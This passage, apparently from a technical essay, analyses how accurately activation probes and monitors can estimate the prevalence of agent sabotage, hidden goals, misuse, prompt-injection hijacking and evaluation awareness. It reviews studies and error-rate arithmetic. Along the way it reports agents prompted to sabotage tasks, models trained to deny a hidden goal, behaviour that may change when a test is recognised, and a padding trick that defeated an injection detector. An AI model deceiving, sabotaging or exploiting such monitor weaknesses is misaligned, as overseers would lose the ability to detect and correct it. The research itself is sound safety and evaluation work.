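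Real scores need not follow bell curves, but AUROC still limits the best γ. If the best γ is J, the ROC curve never rises more than J above the diagonal, so the area under it is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. The best γ is therefore at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)) for any distribution of scores. It is at most 2 × AUROC − 1 if a higher score is always stronger evidence of the property. For an AUROC of 0.96, these limits are 0.72 and 0.92. For 0.70, they are 0.23 and 0.40, so the probe could need from 6 to 20 times as many samples as a perfect one.

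### Deception and sabotage

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used linear probes to detect strategic deception. *Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study from the research organisation FAR.AI, borrows their idea of asking the model a follow-up question. After each action by an agent, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Answering "No" is a lie if the agent has done something unauthorised. The researchers write the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compare the probe's scores for the two.

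The probes learn from 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, half of them containing a statement that the model should know is false. Many are existing question-and-answer examples with an added follow-up, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. The falsehood is nearly always clear from the transcript or from common knowledge, so labelling is much easier than it would be for a hidden state. Based on checks by another language model, about 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

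For the main test, the researchers gave agents an ordinary task and told them to pursue a hidden side task as well. They used 700 runs in SHADE-Arena and 3,140 in BashArena, two test environments for sabotage by agents. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

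A difference of 0.01 matters little for estimating prevalence. By the bell-curve formula, the probe in SHADE-Arena would need about 940 inputs for a tolerance of 5 points, and the text monitor would need about 1,040. The gap is wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged a larger share of the steps after the sabotage began than Kimi K3, a large open model used as a text monitor. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points.

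These figures may not carry over to deployment, for several reasons. The researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used for the test, so the 1% is guaranteed on those steps and could be higher on new data. Commercial models refused so many of the monitoring requests that the comparison with them is unfair. The agents also sabotaged their tasks because they were prompted to. The type of probe sometimes mattered a lot. On Kimi K3, the simplest type reached only 0.89, while the two most elaborate reached 0.98.

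A harder test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. A transcript of such a denial doesn't show whether it is a lie, because another model could truthfully say the same words. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on the last. A much simpler method did about as well. It compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An evaluator who can see those probabilities may therefore not need activations.

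One of the eight models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but is trained to behave normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials with 2% false alarms, so γ was 0.92. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged 2%, no more than its false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model, in its role with free users, may in some sense "believe" it has no such goal. The probe was right not to flag these denials if that is true and missed nearly all of them otherwise, but we can't tell which from the flags alone.

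### Misuse probes at Google

The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues is more useful to an evaluator because it gives error rates for many kinds of input. They trained their probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds as well. The table compares a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt asking it to classify the input:

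| | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
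| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. The researchers made these prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories, often producing prompts about 900,000 tokens long. A 500-token request then makes up about one token in 1,800, so even very high scores on it barely move the average. The probe's γ on long prompts is about 0.004, so estimating the prevalence of attacks to within 5 points would take tens of millions of inputs.

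The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This finds a short attack anywhere in the prompt, but a harmless window is more likely to score high in a longer prompt. One probe that took maximum scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts, which gives a γ of 0.18. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

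Suppose the selected probe flags 10% of a sample of short prompts. If the harmless prompts are ordinary coding requests and the attacks are plain ones, the corrected prevalence is

(0.10 − 0.007) / (0.914 − 0.007) = 10.3%

If the sample comes from a security product, where the harmless prompts are mostly security questions, false alarms account for most of the flags and the prevalence is 3.9%. If the traffic is ordinary but attackers disguise their requests as stories, the prevalence is 16.4%. All three figures use error rates the researchers measured for the same probe at the same threshold. An evaluator therefore has to know roughly what the traffic looks like to interpret a flag rate.

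Google's researchers also combined the two kinds of classifier. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. It cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. To estimate prevalence with the combination, an evaluator would have to calibrate it as a whole.

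### Rare attacks

A classifier can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker, for example in an email the agent reads. These detectors use records of the agent's tool calls rather than its activations, but the same arithmetic applies to probes.

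One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold fixed on its training data, it caught 77.1% of attacked sessions and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the others. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were attacks, it would flag about 15 of them and about 188 harmless sessions, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% for half of its alerts to be correct while still catching the same share of attacks.

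The detector's γ is 0.58, close to the best value of 0.59 that the bell-curve formula gives for this AUROC. An evaluator could still use it to estimate how common attacks are. If the attack rate were 2%, an interval of ±1 percentage point would require about 18,600 sessions by the normal approximation, compared with about 750 for a perfect detector.

That calculation needs the right false-alarm rate, and Abbasi and colleagues found that this rate depended heavily on the type of harmless session. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of those designed to be hard to tell from attacks. The harder kind made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test set. If 2% of sessions in deployment are attacks and the rest are ordinary, the detector flags 13.1% of all sessions, and correcting that figure with the test set's error rates gives a prevalence of −10.5%. If the harmless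 sessions are all of the harder kind instead, the same 2% attack rate gives a corrected prevalence of 35%.

Monitors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a particular threshold. AlignmentCheck, another monitor, is a prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's action serves a goal the user didn't set. On recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and the Claude version only 3.8%. If 2% of runs were attacks, about one in ten of the Llama version's alerts would be correct, compared with about one in three of the Claude version's.

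The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained did not generalize to new data. One that used the full text of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, the benchmark it was trained on, but 0.520 on AgentDojo. It had largely learned patterns that came from how AgentDrift's data was generated. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. A probe can learn the same kind of accidental cue from activations.

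Attackers can also exploit such cues. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the detector's sensitivity fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still have fooled the agent.

### How much training data a probe needs

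Developers can sometimes raise γ with better training data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* tests this for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Language models wrote 10 to 590 training conversations for each probe, and the author tested the probes on 14 separate sets of conversations.

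On Gemma 3 27B, probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving noticeably after 110 to 170 training examples. Probes for instruction-following needed at least 350 to level off. Four models wrote the examples, and with examples from two of them, the instruction-following probes were still improving at 590. Cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered AUROC by up to 0.21 for the instruction-following probes, but by only a few hundredths for the others.

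Within one kind of conversation, instruction-following is no harder to learn than the other two properties. For all three, about 7 to 11 examples of that kind typically gave half of the possible improvement. But an instruction-following probe trained on one kind of conversation had a typical AUROC of 0.80 on other kinds, compared with 0.98 for a high-stakes probe. Someone training a probe for instruction-following therefore has to think of each way a reply can fail, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document the user supplied, and include examples of each.

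Poor training data increase the number of inputs needed for the later measurement. When the prompts for the writing models didn't describe the test conversations, instruction probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 after 590 examples. Probes trained on conversations from the test sets reached 0.98, so the activations did contain the information. The bell-curve formula gives a γ of 0.30 for the first probe and 0.85 for the second, so the first would need about eight times as many deployment inputs to estimate the same prevalence.

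The probes in *Telling FIBS* were still improving at about 153,000 examples, probably because multi-step sabotage by agents looked quite unlike most of the conversations the probes had learned from.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The published case closest to Srivastava's proposal concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for this internal state in transcripts from both tests and real traffic, and recorded a yes or no for each transcript.

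Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. The announcement gives no sample sizes or intervals for these percentages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's response and had the autoencoder describe the activations at each. A language model then checked the descriptions for mentions of a test, and they flagged the transcript if it found at least one. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

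That 97% measures how well the grader reads descriptions, not how often the descriptions are right about the model. Measuring the latter would require transcripts for which we know what the model believed, and nobody has them. The paper therefore describes no correction for errors, so the 26% is a raw flag rate, like the 18% in the 1,000-input example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their measure is suitable for comparing conditions but not for estimating absolute levels.

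The researchers had good evidence for the comparisons. They found more recognition in tests than in real use. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from recognising a test, the flag rate rose or fell as expected. When they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, the flag rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests they tried, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

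A rough correction shows how much is missing. As a control, the researchers examined 50 internal coding sessions that weren't tests. They flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, and treated the resulting 4% as an approximate noise level. With so few sessions, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. If the rate is 4%, the prevalence of recognition on SWE-bench Verified is

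(0.26 − 0.04) / (α₁ − 0.04)

where α₁ is the unknown sensitivity. This is 23% if the method catches every case, 48% if it catches half and 85% if it catches three in ten.

The sensitivity is probably well below 1. On a test in which Claude has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude openly wrote that it suspected it was being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged. The method sampled fifty tokens from responses of several thousand, and often missed the passage where Claude wrote this. If the signs of recognition occupy 1% of a response, fifty random tokens miss them about 60% of the time.

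This uncertainty affects how far anyone can trust behavioural tests. A model might take destructive actions only when it doesn't recognise a test. The triggers would then be the unrecognised tests, and ε would be their share of test inputs. If the method catches every case of recognition, the 16% flag rate from the destructive-coding test and a 4% false-alarm rate give an ε of about 0.88, and a handful of tests would expose the model. If the method catches only 16% of cases, the same rates imply that the model recognised every test, so ε is 0 and no number of tests would expose it.

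### Probes for test recognition in open models

The autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Linear probes need much less computation. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used 203 pairs of prompts to build probes for 11 open models. He then tested the probes on 400 questions, half describing a test and half describing real use. The best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.586 to 0.873 across the models, and larger models did not reliably score higher.

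Two months later, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) used only 16 pairs, each contrasting "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tested six models on prompts from real chats and from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In every model, at least one layer gave an AUROC above 0.7.

The two studies' results are fairly consistent, given how much their models and test data differ. By the bell-curve formula, an AUROC of 0.873 multiplies the number of samples needed by 3, one of 0.7 by 12, and one of 0.586 by 67. These factors are probably too low, because both studies report the layer that did best on the test data. With 200 questions of each type, an uninformative probe could by chance reach an AUROC of about 0.56 at the best of several dozen layers, not far below the lowest result.

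Manek also asked each model directly whether a question described a test, and concludes that the probes generally detect more than the models express. But he compares the probes' AUROC with the models' accuracy, and these are on different scales. Half the questions describe a test, so the best accuracy a probe allows is (1 + γ)/2, and the bell-curve formula gives an estimate of it:

| Model | Probe's AUROC | Best accuracy this implies | Accuracy when asked |
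|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 3B** | 0.792 | 72% | 48% |
| **Qwen 2.5 14B** | 0.754 | 69% | 62% |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 0.756 | 69% | 77% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 0.660 | 61% | 61% |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 0.586 | 56% | 51% |

For both Qwen models, the probe still does better on this scale than asking the model. For one Gemma model the two methods tie, and for another the probe does worse.

Heidari and colleagues compared their probes' scores with what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that it suspected a test. The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted which responses would show suspicion, with rank correlations below 0.19 in absolute value, and for most models a random direction in the activations did about as well. However, pushing activations in the probe's "test" direction made three of the four models they tried write more about being in a test, so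 the direction can influence what a model writes.

The probes may partly be detecting the format of a prompt. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. They then varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best AUROC dropped to 0.622, and some models that had seemed good at the task fell to about chance because they had relied on format.

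Nayan and colleagues report that probes reached AUROCs above 0.98 even on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance. But Devbunova (2026), whom they cite, found that probes trained to separate benchmark questions from chats mostly respond to the prompt's format. Such a probe would flag a student who pastes in a multiple-choice exam question. On real traffic, it would measure how many users do this rather than how often the model represents a prompt as a test.

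The labels would be a problem even for a probe that ignores format. All these studies label a prompt by whether it comes from, or describes, a test, but a model may fail to recognise a test or may mistake a real conversation for one. Suppose a model recognises 40% of tests and never mistakes a real conversation for a test. A perfect probe for recognition would flag 40% of the test prompts and none of the others, and its AUROC against these labels would be 0.70. A mediocre probe on a model that recognises every test could get the same score. An evaluator who took the perfect probe's sensitivity to be 0.4 would divide its flag rate by 0.4 and report two and a half times the true rate of recognition.
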